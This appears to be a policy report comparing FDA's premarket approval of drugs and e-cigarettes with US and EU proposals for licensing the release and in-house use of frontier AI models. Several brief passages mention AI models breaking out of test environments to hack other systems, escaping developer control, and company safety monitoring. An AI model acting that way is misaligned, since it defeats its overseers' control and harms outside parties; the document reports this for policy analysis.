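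The government replies that the offence still requires a sale or shipment. A company that printed the packets but never shipped any walnuts would not breach section 505(a), and neither would a newspaper that printed the same sentence. In their Supreme Court brief in *Whitaker v. Thompson*, Clement, Keisler and colleagues (2004) argued that Whitaker's obstacle was the approval requirement, which he had never challenged. They said FDA had merely taken him "at [his] word" about what the product was for. Similarly, in other areas of law, carrying a crowbar is normally legal, but carrying one to commit a burglary can be a crime, and a text message about the plan can help to prove it.

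This reply is convincing for walnuts and saw palmetto. If the First Amendment prevented FDA from considering a seller's claims, anyone could sell an untested substance as a food while advertising it as a cure for cancer. The government could only sue afterwards, and it would have to prove the claims false. FDA notes in its guidance that Congress created review before sale because acting afterwards does not prevent the initial harm to patients.

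It is less convincing for off-label promotion. The drug is already lawfully on sale, doctors may lawfully prescribe it for the unapproved use, and the company may know that they do. The company's statements can then be almost the only difference between a lawful shipment and an unlawful one. FDA has also weakened the argument by describing the law as a rule about promotion. Steptoe quotes a 1996 notice in which the agency referred to statutory requirements that "prohibit companies from promoting products for unapproved uses".

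*Western States* suggests a way to tell the two kinds of rule apart. In that case too, a product could lose its exemption from approval because the pharmacy advertised it. But the government was using advertising as a rough sign of how much the pharmacy was producing, which it could have measured or capped directly. A claim that walnuts cure arthritis is direct evidence that the company is selling them as a treatment, which is what FDA has to determine. FDA has few other ways to find out, because a walnut sold as a medicine looks the same as one sold as a snack.

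## What still reaches people without authorisation

While the Ohio company waits for FDA to decide on its migraine drug, doctors can already prescribe amitriptyline to prevent migraines, although FDA has approved it only for depression. Doctors, pharmacists and health officials have several lawful ways to supply treatments that FDA has not approved for a particular use, or has not approved at all. Ordinary shops also openly sell unauthorised e-cigarettes, although this is unlawful.

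### Off-label prescribing

Section 505(a) does not stop the doctor, because it applies to whoever introduces an unapproved drug into commerce, and the makers of amitriptyline have approval to sell it. How a doctor then uses the drug is medical practice, which the states regulate by licensing doctors. Congress wrote this principle into the Act for devices in 1997. Under section 1006, nothing in the Act limits a practitioner's authority to prescribe a lawfully marketed device to a patient for any condition. The Act has no matching section for drugs, but FDA has taken the same position on them for decades.

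In 2020 FDA banned electric-shock devices that a Massachusetts school used to control self-harm and aggression in people with disabilities, but left similar devices available for other purposes, such as quitting smoking. The D.C. Circuit struck down the ban in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. FDA* (2021), ruling that banning one use of a lawful device interfered with medical practice. In 2022 Congress gave FDA the power to ban a device for a particular use.

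Off-label use is common, and the evidence behind it is uneven. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006), Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in 2001 was off-label, and found little or no scientific support for 73% of the off-label use. The figures are old, and a treatment without good trials may still work, but these results suggest that FDA approval controls which drugs reach pharmacies much more tightly than it controls what doctors use them for.

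### Compounding

A child who cannot swallow tablets may need a drug as a liquid that no company sells. Under section 503A, a licensed pharmacist can make it on a doctor's prescription without FDA approval or following the manufacturing rules for drug factories. Nobody could run clinical trials on a medicine made for one child, so Congress exempted such medicines and left most of the supervision to state pharmacy boards.

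The exemption does not cover a pharmacist who regularly makes what are essentially copies of a drug already on sale. Otherwise a manufacturer could avoid approval by calling itself a pharmacy.

In 2012 the New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts pharmacy that operated more like a factory, shipped contaminated steroid injections around the country. More than 750 people fell ill and more than 60 died. The next year Congress created section 503B, which lets "outsourcing facilities" supply hospitals without a prescription for each patient if they register with FDA, accept its inspections and follow its manufacturing rules. They may copy an approved drug only while it is on FDA's shortage list.

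### Patients and emergencies that cannot wait

Three other routes let people receive products that FDA has not approved for any use.

| Route | Who can receive the product | Who has to agree | What they need to know about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded access | Patients with a serious condition, no satisfactory alternative and no way into a trial | The doctor, the company, FDA and an ethics committee | The possible benefit justifies the risk |
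| Right to try | Patients with a life-threatening condition who have exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial | The doctor, the company and the patient | The drug has completed a phase 1 trial and is still in development |
| Emergency use authorisation | Anyone the authorisation covers | The health secretary, who declares that an emergency justifies it, and FDA | It may be effective, and its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks |

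Expanded access extends the research exemption to treatment. FDA allows nearly all the requests it receives, and can do so by telephone in an emergency. A company may still refuse to supply the drug, for example because it has only enough for its trials. Congress passed the right-to-try law in 2018 to remove FDA from the decision, but the law does not require companies to take part, and few have. The D.C. Circuit held in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007) that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to unapproved drugs.

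An emergency use authorisation is still permission from FDA, but the agency grants it on weaker evidence and for a limited time. FDA authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's covid vaccine this way in December 2020 and fully approved it the following August. The agency can also revoke an emergency authorisation quickly. It authorised hydroxychloroquine for hospital patients with covid in March 2020 and revoked the authorisation in under three months, whereas Makena stayed on sale for more than three years after its confirmatory trial failed. Doctors could still prescribe hydroxychloroquine for covid after the revocation, because FDA had already approved it for malaria and lupus.

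### E-cigarettes on sale without an order

No such exemption covers most of the e-cigarettes in American shops. By May 2026 FDA had authorised 45 e-cigarette products and 26 nicotine pouches, according to Regulatory Oversight, a law-firm blog. In August FDA authorised three more e-cigarette products, all part of the JUUL2 system, and by November it listed 67 pouches. But GAO (2026), the audit office that works for Congress, put the number of e-cigarette types on sale at more than 6,000 when 39 were authorised.

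Unauthorised e-cigarettes still reach people partly because the products arrived before the rules. E-cigarettes reached the US market in 2007, and FDA did not bring them under the tobacco law until 2016. It then let companies keep selling existing products while they applied, and in practice it mostly tolerated those products while it reviewed the applications. FDA therefore had to remove thousands of established products from shops, which is harder than keeping new ones out.

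The best estimates of the unauthorised share of e-cigarette sales come from checkout scanner data, which researchers compare with FDA's list of authorised products. The CDC Foundation, using data from the research company NielsenIQ, reports that authorised products made up 13.7% of dollar sales in physical shops in March 2024. *U.S. retail sales data show 86% of e-cigarette sales are for illegal products*, by the anti-tobacco group Truth Initiative, takes its figure from the remainder. In December 2025, the unauthorised share in convenience and grocery stores was 69.4%, according to a newer estimate based on scanner data from Circana. Most of those unauthorised products were disposable devices in flavours that may appeal to young people.

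The drop from 86% to 69% does not show that illegal sales collapsed, because the two estimates come from different companies' data. FDA also authorised JUUL's device and pods in July 2025, so their sales then counted as lawful even though the products were the same. Both figures may also be too low. *The Impact of US Food and Drug Administration's Advisory and Enforcement Actions*, a study of the Esco Bars brand, notes that NielsenIQ's data leave out vape shops and online stores, which probably sell a higher proportion of unauthorised products.

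GAO reports that the government seized 3 million e-cigarettes from China in October 2024, worth about $76 million at retail, and more than 2 million products from distributors and shops in seven states in September 2025. That month the health department and customs also announced the seizure of $86.5 million worth of illegal e-cigarettes, according to FDA's *2025 News and Events* (2025). Action against particular brands has also had some effect. After FDA blocked imports of Esco Bars and Elf Bars in 2023, both fell out of the ten best-selling disposable devices the next year, but other brands replaced them.

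FDA will lose its simplest way of fining shops in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi if a recent court ruling stands. On 30 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for those states, threw out a fine that FDA had imposed on a Texas retailer for selling unauthorised products. The judges held, two to one, that the fine violated the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees jury trials in many civil cases (Dickos, 2026, *Barn-Burned*). They relied on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court stopped the financial regulator from using in-house judges to impose fines for fraud.

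### The enforcement guidance of May 2026

On 8 May 2026 FDA announced that it would mostly not act against some unauthorised products. This is enforcement discretion, an agency's choice not to act against something that remains unlawful. In *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026), FDA repeats that all new tobacco products sold without authorisation are illegal. But it "generally does not intend to prioritize enforcement" against an e-cigarette or pouch whose application has passed two preliminary checks and is awaiting scientific review. If an e-cigarette has a flavour other than tobacco, FDA must also have found that the application contains the data needed to judge it. A modified version of an authorised product can qualify once its application has been pending for more than 180 days.

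The policy does not cover products that look like toys or phones, or that carry cartoon characters. FDA may also act against unusually dangerous products, such as those that could catch fire or lack child-resistant packaging. It plans to publish a list of the products it does not intend to pursue, but being listed guarantees nothing and does not affect whether FDA will authorise the product.

The policy covers only applications submitted on or after 4 November 2021, according to National Law Review's *FDA's New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance* (2026). A company that met FDA's main deadline in September 2020 and is still waiting for an answer does not benefit. Many states use nearly the opposite test, keeping directories of e-cigarettes that shops may sell under state law and often including products whose makers applied by September 2020. As of June 2026, 16 states had laws restricting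 sales based on application status, according to *E-Cigarette Directory Laws, Sales, and Product Availability From 3 Early-Adopting US States*. A shop could therefore stock a product that its state allows but that FDA still treats as a priority for enforcement.

A shop that sells a product on FDA's list is breaking the same law as before, but is less likely to be punished. Two days before the change, FDA still stated on its website that it had "not adopted a broad policy of enforcement discretion", according to Regulatory Oversight. Some of the officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of the policy the night before FDA published it, according to Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). Three days after publication, 21 state attorneys general asked the agency to reconsider.

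In July, the American Lung Association and other health groups sued FDA in a federal court in Maryland. They argue that the policy permits sales the statute forbids, potentially of thousands of products (American Lung Association, 2026). Dickos (2026), in *A New FDA Tobacco Enforcement Guidance Lawsuit*, remarks that people sue FDA both when it enforces the tobacco law and when it doesn't.

Courts seldom review a decision not to enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked FDA to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections, a use it had never approved. FDA declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should normally leave such choices to the agency. It left open whether judges could intervene if an agency adopted a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. The health groups can also cite a 2019 ruling in which the Maryland court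 struck down an earlier FDA policy that gave e-cigarette companies extra years to apply.

### The fight over denial orders

FDA refuses an application to sell a tobacco product by issuing a marketing denial order. It has refused most flavoured e-cigarettes because their makers had no reliable study, such as Glas's trial, comparing the products' effect on adult smokers with that of tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes.

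Two makers of flavoured nicotine liquids complained that FDA's guidance had suggested they probably would not need long-term studies, and that FDA had then refused their products for lack of such evidence. The full Fifth Circuit agreed with them in 2024. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An agency may not mislead applicants by changing its position without acknowledging and explaining the change, but the justices found FDA's denials sufficiently consistent with its earlier guidance, which had never promised that any particular kind of evidence would be enough. They also thought that a test based on public health naturally calls for comparing products. They sent the case back for the Fifth Circuit to decide whether it mattered that FDA had not considered the companies' marketing plans.

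The Supreme Court did not decide whether FDA should have adopted the comparison requirement as a formal rule. To make a formal rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them. On 19 August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) held that FDA should have followed that process, and vacated its denial orders against NicQuid, a maker of nicotine liquids, and several other companies.

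Judge Jerry Smith reasoned that an agency can develop policy through individual decisions, but cannot use them to impose a binding requirement on an unlimited number of future applicants. FDA had refused more than 1.2 million flavoured products and, before the Glas decision, had authorised only four menthol ones, by the companies' count. Smith found it implausible that a million separate decisions had been based on practically identical facts. He thought it more likely that staff were checking each application for a comparison study and refusing those without one, and he called the result a de facto ban.

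The approval rate is weak evidence for this, because it would be just as low if companies had submitted a million products without good evidence and FDA had judged each one fairly. The companies had stronger evidence in two internal FDA memos from 2022, which they said required staff to refuse any menthol product without a comparison study. If so, an applicant had no real chance to argue that its product deserved a different test. Public comment could have given companies that chance before FDA adopted the requirement.

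Other judges have seen the requirement differently. In June another Fifth Circuit panel called it "a balancing test, not a ban", as FDA Law Blog reports, although that panel was deciding only whether the tobacco statute required a formal rule. Nine days before the NicQuid ruling, the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Drip More LLC v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*, a case about 64 liquids sold as Candy King, in flavours such as Strawberry Bubblegum. Huie (2026) wrote for the court that neither the tobacco statute nor general administrative law required FDA to make a rule first. In *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026), Tobacco Law Blog expected FDA to challenge the NicQuid decision before the full Fifth Circuit or in the Supreme Court.

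NicQuid won in court but still has no marketing order permitting it to sell its products, because the court sent its applications back to FDA. The ruling may still help the company under state law, because many state directories accept products if a court has suspended or vacated FDA's denial, according to National Law Review.

### Compounded weight-loss drugs

Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss. Demand outgrew supply, and in 2022 FDA put the drug on its shortage list, along with tirzepatide, a similar drug from Eli Lilly. Outsourcing facilities could then lawfully copy both drugs. FDA also stopped treating them as commercially available under section 503A, so ordinary pharmacies could make copies for patients with prescriptions. Telehealth companies, which connect patients with doctors online, sold these copies for much less than the brands'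 list prices.

FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. It gave pharmacies and outsourcing facilities short grace periods, the last of which ended in May 2025. A trade group for outsourcing facilities sued in Texas, arguing that the drugs were still scarce, but the judge refused to block FDA's decisions.

The trade shrank less than you might expect from the change in the law. In August 2025 Novo Nordisk estimated that about a million Americans were still using compounded versions. Some pharmacies had switched to unusual doses or added vitamin B12, and called the result personalised. FDA does not treat a compounded drug as a copy if the prescriber has decided that a change makes a significant difference for that patient. This exception makes sense for someone allergic to an ingredient in the brand-name product, but much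 less so when a company offers the same "personalised" formula to thousands of customers.

FDA treated sales and advertising claims separately. A pharmacy that made copies after the grace periods lost its exemption and was supplying an unapproved new drug, whatever it claimed on its website. In September 2025 FDA sent warning letters to telehealth companies, including Hims & Hers, about their advertising. It objected to statements implying that compounded products were the same as approved ones, such as the statement that they contained the same active ingredient as Wegovy. Under section 502(bb), misleading advertising makes a compounded drug misbranded, even if the pharmacy was entitled to make it. This rule avoids the problem in *Western States* because pharmacies can still advertise truthfully.

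In February 2026 Hims & Hers launched a compounded semaglutide pill, and FDA announced that it would restrict the active ingredients used in mass-marketed copies. The company withdrew the pill within days.

### Where a sales ban holds

FDA's ban works much better for brand-name prescription drugs than for e-cigarettes, in large part because people buy them differently.

| | Brand-name prescription drugs | Compounded weight-loss drugs | E-cigarettes |
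|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | One manufacturer per brand, with licensed wholesalers and pharmacies | Many licensed pharmacies, often working with telehealth companies | Thousands of products, many imported, sold in small shops |
| Tracing the goods | Serial numbers on packages | Pharmacy and prescription records | Difficult, especially when importers misdescribe shipments |
| Who pays | Mostly insurers, which generally require approval | Mostly patients | Customers |

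A drug manufacturer is easy for FDA to find and has factories, a reputation and other approvals to lose, so a single letter may be enough to make it comply. Hims & Hers was in a similar position because it was a large public company that FDA could name in an announcement. The maker of an unauthorised vape may be abroad and can start again under another brand. Shops are easier to find, but there are very many of them, and some have no licence that a regulator could take away. *Illegal markets for cigarettes and e-cigarettes* cites an estimate of about 8,000 unlicensed smoke shops in New York City, roughly twice the number of licensed tobacco retailers and cannabis dispensaries.

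Insurers reinforce the ban on unapproved drugs by not covering them, since few patients would pay full price for an expensive drug. This check was weak for weight-loss drugs because many insurers did not cover even the approved versions for weight loss. Patients were already paying for themselves and had good reason to choose the cheapest. Insurers have never covered e-cigarettes, so this check doesn't exist for them. Regulatory Oversight reports that state attorneys general are trying to create a substitute by pressing payment companies to cut off merchants that sell illegal e-cigarettes.

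These products differ in other ways, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much each factor matters. Demand is probably just as important. People turned to compounded semaglutide when the approved drug was scarce or too expensive, and customers who want a fruit-flavoured vape have had almost no lawful product to buy. FDA can draw some of them away from illegal sellers by authorising products such as the Glas pods, but each new flavour it allows may also attract teenagers who would not otherwise have vaped.

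## Which acts a similar rule for AI would cover

To write an AI version of section 505(a), Congress would have to choose which act needs permission. That choice matters more for AI than it did for drugs, because an unapproved drug does nothing while it sits in a company's storeroom, but an AI developer can use a new model itself the day training ends.

Suppose a company in Ohio has trained a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The product is a file of model weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The company could face any of four rules:

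- A rule on sale requires permission before anyone pays for the model or for access to it.
- A rule on distribution requires permission before anyone outside the company gets the model or access to it, paid or free.
- A rule on deployment requires permission before anyone uses the model for real work, including the company's own staff.
- A rule on development requires permission before the company trains the model.

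The table applies these rules to seven acts, which roughly match the seven things the Ohio drug company might have done with its migraine drug.

| Act | Sale | Distribution | Deployment, including in-house | Development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model | No | No | No | Yes |
| Uses it in-house | No | No | Yes | Only if staff use it to build another model |
| Gives partners access | Only if they pay | Yes | Yes | No |
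| Sells access online | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Releases the weights free | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publishes a paper about it | No | No | No | No |
| Advertises it | No | No | No | No |

A rule that covered only development would require a company to get permission once, before training, and the company could then do what it liked with the finished model. Congress could combine this with a rule on one of the other acts.

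None of the four rules covers a paper or an advertisement. If a paper included a link for downloading the weights, only the link would count as a release. Whether releasing weights is itself a form of publishing is a separate constitutional question.

Section 505(a) is a rule on distribution, because it applies to free shipments as well as sales. But Congress could not simply replace "new drug" with "frontier model" in the statute. When a company sells access online, customers send requests to its computers and receive answers, but the weights never move. A ban on shipping models could therefore miss most of the AI business. It might also cover a company copying weights to its own data centre in another state, as the drug law covers a company moving stock to a warehouse.

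A rule for AI could list the ways a model can reach people. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, lists four: releasing the weights for download; releasing the weights, code and training data under an open-source licence; running the model for users over the internet; and putting it on their devices. The draft also treats a person who substantially modifies an existing model as the developer of the new version.

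### Free weights and in-house use

A rule that covered only sales would miss model weights released for free, which may be the hardest kind of release to control. If a company sells access online, it can watch for misuse, block a customer or shut the model down. It can do none of these things once other people have downloaded the weights. Companies have business reasons to give weights away, such as attracting developers who later buy other services. The rule would require permission from another company that charged for running the free model, but not from the company that released it.

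Neither a rule on sale nor a rule on distribution would cover in-house use of a model, because nothing leaves the company. But using a model in-house is more like giving a drug to employees, which FDA treats as a clinical investigation, than like keeping the drug in a laboratory, which a drug company is free to do.

The model can also affect people outside the company. Staff may let it write software, run experiments or operate computers connected to the internet. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, press release from her office, November 2026). A model can do that before it is sold. Thieves could also steal the weights of a model that the company never meant to release.

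A company can also use an unreleased model to help build the next one. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make developers tell the government about this kind of work. The duty to disclose would not require them to get permission.

### Toner's objection to release barriers

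Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, objects that barriers to release lengthen how long only the companies have their newest models. If the danger comes mainly from what companies do with models in-house, requiring a permit for release could leave the dangerous period unregulated and make it longer.

The longer a review takes, the further the public's models would fall behind those a developer's staff can use. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months and normally releases it two months later. Its staff then have a better model than the public for two months in every six. If a review adds four months, they always have a better model, and if it adds ten, they are always two models ahead. Outside researchers would have less chance to find faults in the newest models, and the company would have more time as the only one able to gain from them.

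One reply is to require permission for in-house use too, so that the company can't use the model while the public waits. This meets the objection but would be hard to carry out. The company has to run a model to test it, so the law would need to separate testing from use, and inspectors would have to see what happens on the company's computers. Drug law has a similar boundary between research and supply, but a drug trial has named patients and a written plan, while an engineer can move from testing a model to working with it in the same afternoon.

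Congress could instead let the company use the model during the review but require it to report what it is doing. This would not shorten the wait, but officials would at least know about the model. The length of the review could also depend on the type of release. A company can withdraw online access if a problem appears but cannot withdraw free weights, so the weights could get a long review and online access a short one.

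Toner's objection is strongest against a slow review that covers only release, and much weaker against a 30-day review. Models can also stay inside companies without a permit requirement, because developers sometimes hold them back by choice. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that Anthropic originally decided for itself which organisations could use its Mythos cybersecurity model, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

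### From "FDA for AI" to the order of 2 June

In May 2026 the White House was preparing an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had publicly compared the planned framework to FDA. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) explains why the comparison was poor. Under the leaked draft, companies could choose to give the government access to certain frontier models 90 days before launch. A company that declined could still launch its model, whereas a drug company cannot launch a drug without FDA authorisation.

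The draft also stated that it did not "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump still called off the signing on the day it was planned, saying the order "could have been a blocker". David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had worried that the voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory, according to Görgen.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that sets up a framework through which developers can "provide the Federal Government with access to covered frontier models", as quoted in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The early access period is now up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework.

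Law firms describe the order's clause on licensing differently. K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* calls it an explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for developing or distributing models. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* says the order disclaims any authority to create such requirements. The second description is safer. A president can say what his own order does not authorise, but he cannot use an order to stop Congress from passing a licensing law. A disclaimer in an order also does not remove powers that agencies hold under statute.

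The order's firmest language concerns people who misuse AI. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing criminal laws against those who use AI to break into computers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. Those laws apply to a hacker whether or not the developer had shown its model to the government.

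Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form" but points out that the order sets up much of what a mandatory review would need, including classified tests run by the National Security Agency (NSA) and a set period before release. Congress could later make this process compulsory without designing a new one. For now, a developer can skip it without violating the order.

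### Export licences and control over partners

The government used a different kind of power in June, when it required export licences for Anthropic models. This requirement is binding, because exporting without a required licence is an offence. Export law mainly regulates who receives a technology and in which country. Like section 505(a), it can apply to a transfer that nobody pays for. It can also apply inside the United States if a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national, including one of its own employees.

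An export licence is a poor substitute for a general permit. Without one, the company can still supply American customers in the United States, and an American team can keep using the model in-house. Officials can also refuse a licence because they distrust the recipient, even if the model is safe.

By July the White House was also dictating which organisations in the US got access to frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a CNBC report cited by Constantin and based on two people familiar with the matter. The government now had to approve the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme. The White House called participation voluntary.

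Both descriptions could be accurate. A company may have no legal duty to submit its list and still think it unwise to refuse, especially if it sells to the government or needs export licences. If the report is right, giving partners access was the act that most clearly needed permission in practice, though the June order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Unlike a company that shipped an unapproved drug, one that ignored the White House could be prosecuted only if it had broken some other law.

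### The September accord

In September the White House issued another executive order, and on 29 September Trump signed an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agreement contained safety promises but no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on a timetable.

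By 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Standards for controlling models follow in January, along with reviews by company boards, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which called the accord "nonbinding", and Faisal reports that it has no penalties for missed dates. The accord deals with how companies supervise their models, so it could improve safety during in-house use, which a release permit would not cover. But a company that had not hired an auditor by 1 January could still release a model.

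### FRONTIER: broad verbs and a light condition

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and give the government power to block dangerous ones. They differ in which acts need something from the regulator beforehand.

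The oldest proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on 23 July, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. The July text is still worth reading closely because it defines its verbs carefully.

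The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party in interstate or foreign commerce, for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This covers free weights, because the definition doesn't mention price, and online access, because it doesn't require the weights to be transferred. It excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, much as drug law exempts shipments for research. Giving partners access to Mythos to secure their own systems would probably count as deployment, because they would be using the model rather than just testing it.

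In-house use is not deployment under the bill, since no third party is involved, but large developers would still have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from it, normally every three months. The largest would also have to hire licensed independent organisations to assess those risks and the risks from release.

One sentence of the bill creates a register of large developers, though it can look like a licensing requirement. Under it, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement, which covers training and in-house use. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company pays a fee with it. The sentence gives officials no power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for operating without an entry is $10,000 a day.

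Before or when deploying a model, a developer would also have to publish a report on it, including its intended uses and the results of any catastrophic risk assessments. The developer wouldn't have to wait for a reply before deploying it.

The bill would stop AI work mainly through emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Broadly, that means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An order could apply to everyone or only to particular users, purposes or channels.

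An emergency order resembles a clinical hold on a drug trial more than a drug approval, because the company may go ahead unless the government stops it. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. Under the July bill, a company could sell an unproven model unless the Secretary found an imminent risk, whereas FDA would have to refuse an unproven drug.

Emergency orders also have limited reach once weights are public. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. It would cover versions made by modifying the weights. It would not seem to bind a stranger who had already downloaded the model and was working alone.

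The July bill defines large developers partly by revenue, although it otherwise avoids making payment the test. To count as large, a company and its affiliates must have had revenue of more than $50 million over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A well-funded laboratory that gave its models away, or kept them all in-house, might have too little revenue to qualify. It would then escape the register and the regular summaries on in-house risk, though the Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it.

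### MONITOR and SAFE

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). It is the closest of the three bills to FDA's system for new drugs. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing a model. They add that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That account of the current approach matches CNBC's report better than the text of the June order. Toner's objection applies most strongly to MONITOR because the approval concerns release.

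The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, tries to address in-house use directly. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before "internal or external deployment", in the words of Hashim and colleagues. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

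SAFE also covers development. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into building them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Section 505(a) has no comparable rule, so a drug company may invent as many drugs as it likes, as quickly as it can.

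Timing could weaken the bill. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. A developer on the six-month schedule imagined above would finish three more models in that time.

SAFE was still a discussion draft in December. None of the three bills is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

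### Other proposals to test or block models

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before making them available to the marketplace (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

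A rule could require developers to submit a model for testing without requiring them to get approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a blueprint that would make evaluation before release compulsory but give the government no power to block deployment. Such a requirement would work like the advance notice that Glas must give FDA of its advertisements.

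By the autumn, more proposals included a power to block. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government stop unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. It would let the government block a model's release or use, but only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

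The word "use" means that Anthropic's draft could apply to in-house work. But Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that, because of its high threshold, the bill would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. A narrow power to block can have that effect if it replaces broader powers, but not if it is added to them.

The table sorts the main measures by the act they concern.

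| Measure | Act it concerns | Does the developer need a yes first? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May draft order ("FDA for AI") | Release | No | Abandoned |
| Order of 2 June | Release | No | In force, voluntary for developers |
| Export licences for Anthropic models | Transfer to foreign recipients | Yes | Binding while the requirement lasts |
| White House review of partner lists | Partner access | Reportedly yes | Officially voluntary |
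| September accord | Monitoring and auditing of models | No | Voluntary, without penalties |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Deployment, with reports on in-house use | No, but the government can order a stop | Proposed, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Yes | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | In-house use and release, with possible limits on development | Testing comes first, and the government can block release | Discussion draft |

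Of these measures, only the export licences legally required a developer to get permission before supplying a model. The July bill and SAFE show that American legislators have noticed the in-house gap, though they would close it in different ways.

### Free release and in-house use under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding, and its main trigger is "placing on the market", which European law also uses for medicines. The Act defines this as first making an AI system or general-purpose model available on the EU market. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge".

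A company that releases free weights as part of its business in Europe can therefore place a model on the market without selling anything, though a hobbyist who shares a model outside any commercial activity may not be placing it on the market. The Act also excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, a category aimed at the most capable models.

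The second trigger, "putting into service", means supplying an AI system for first use, either to the organisation that will use it or "for own use". A bank that builds a system and uses it to score its own loan applicants has put it into service, even if it supplies the system to nobody else. This appears to close the gap for systems built and used in-house.

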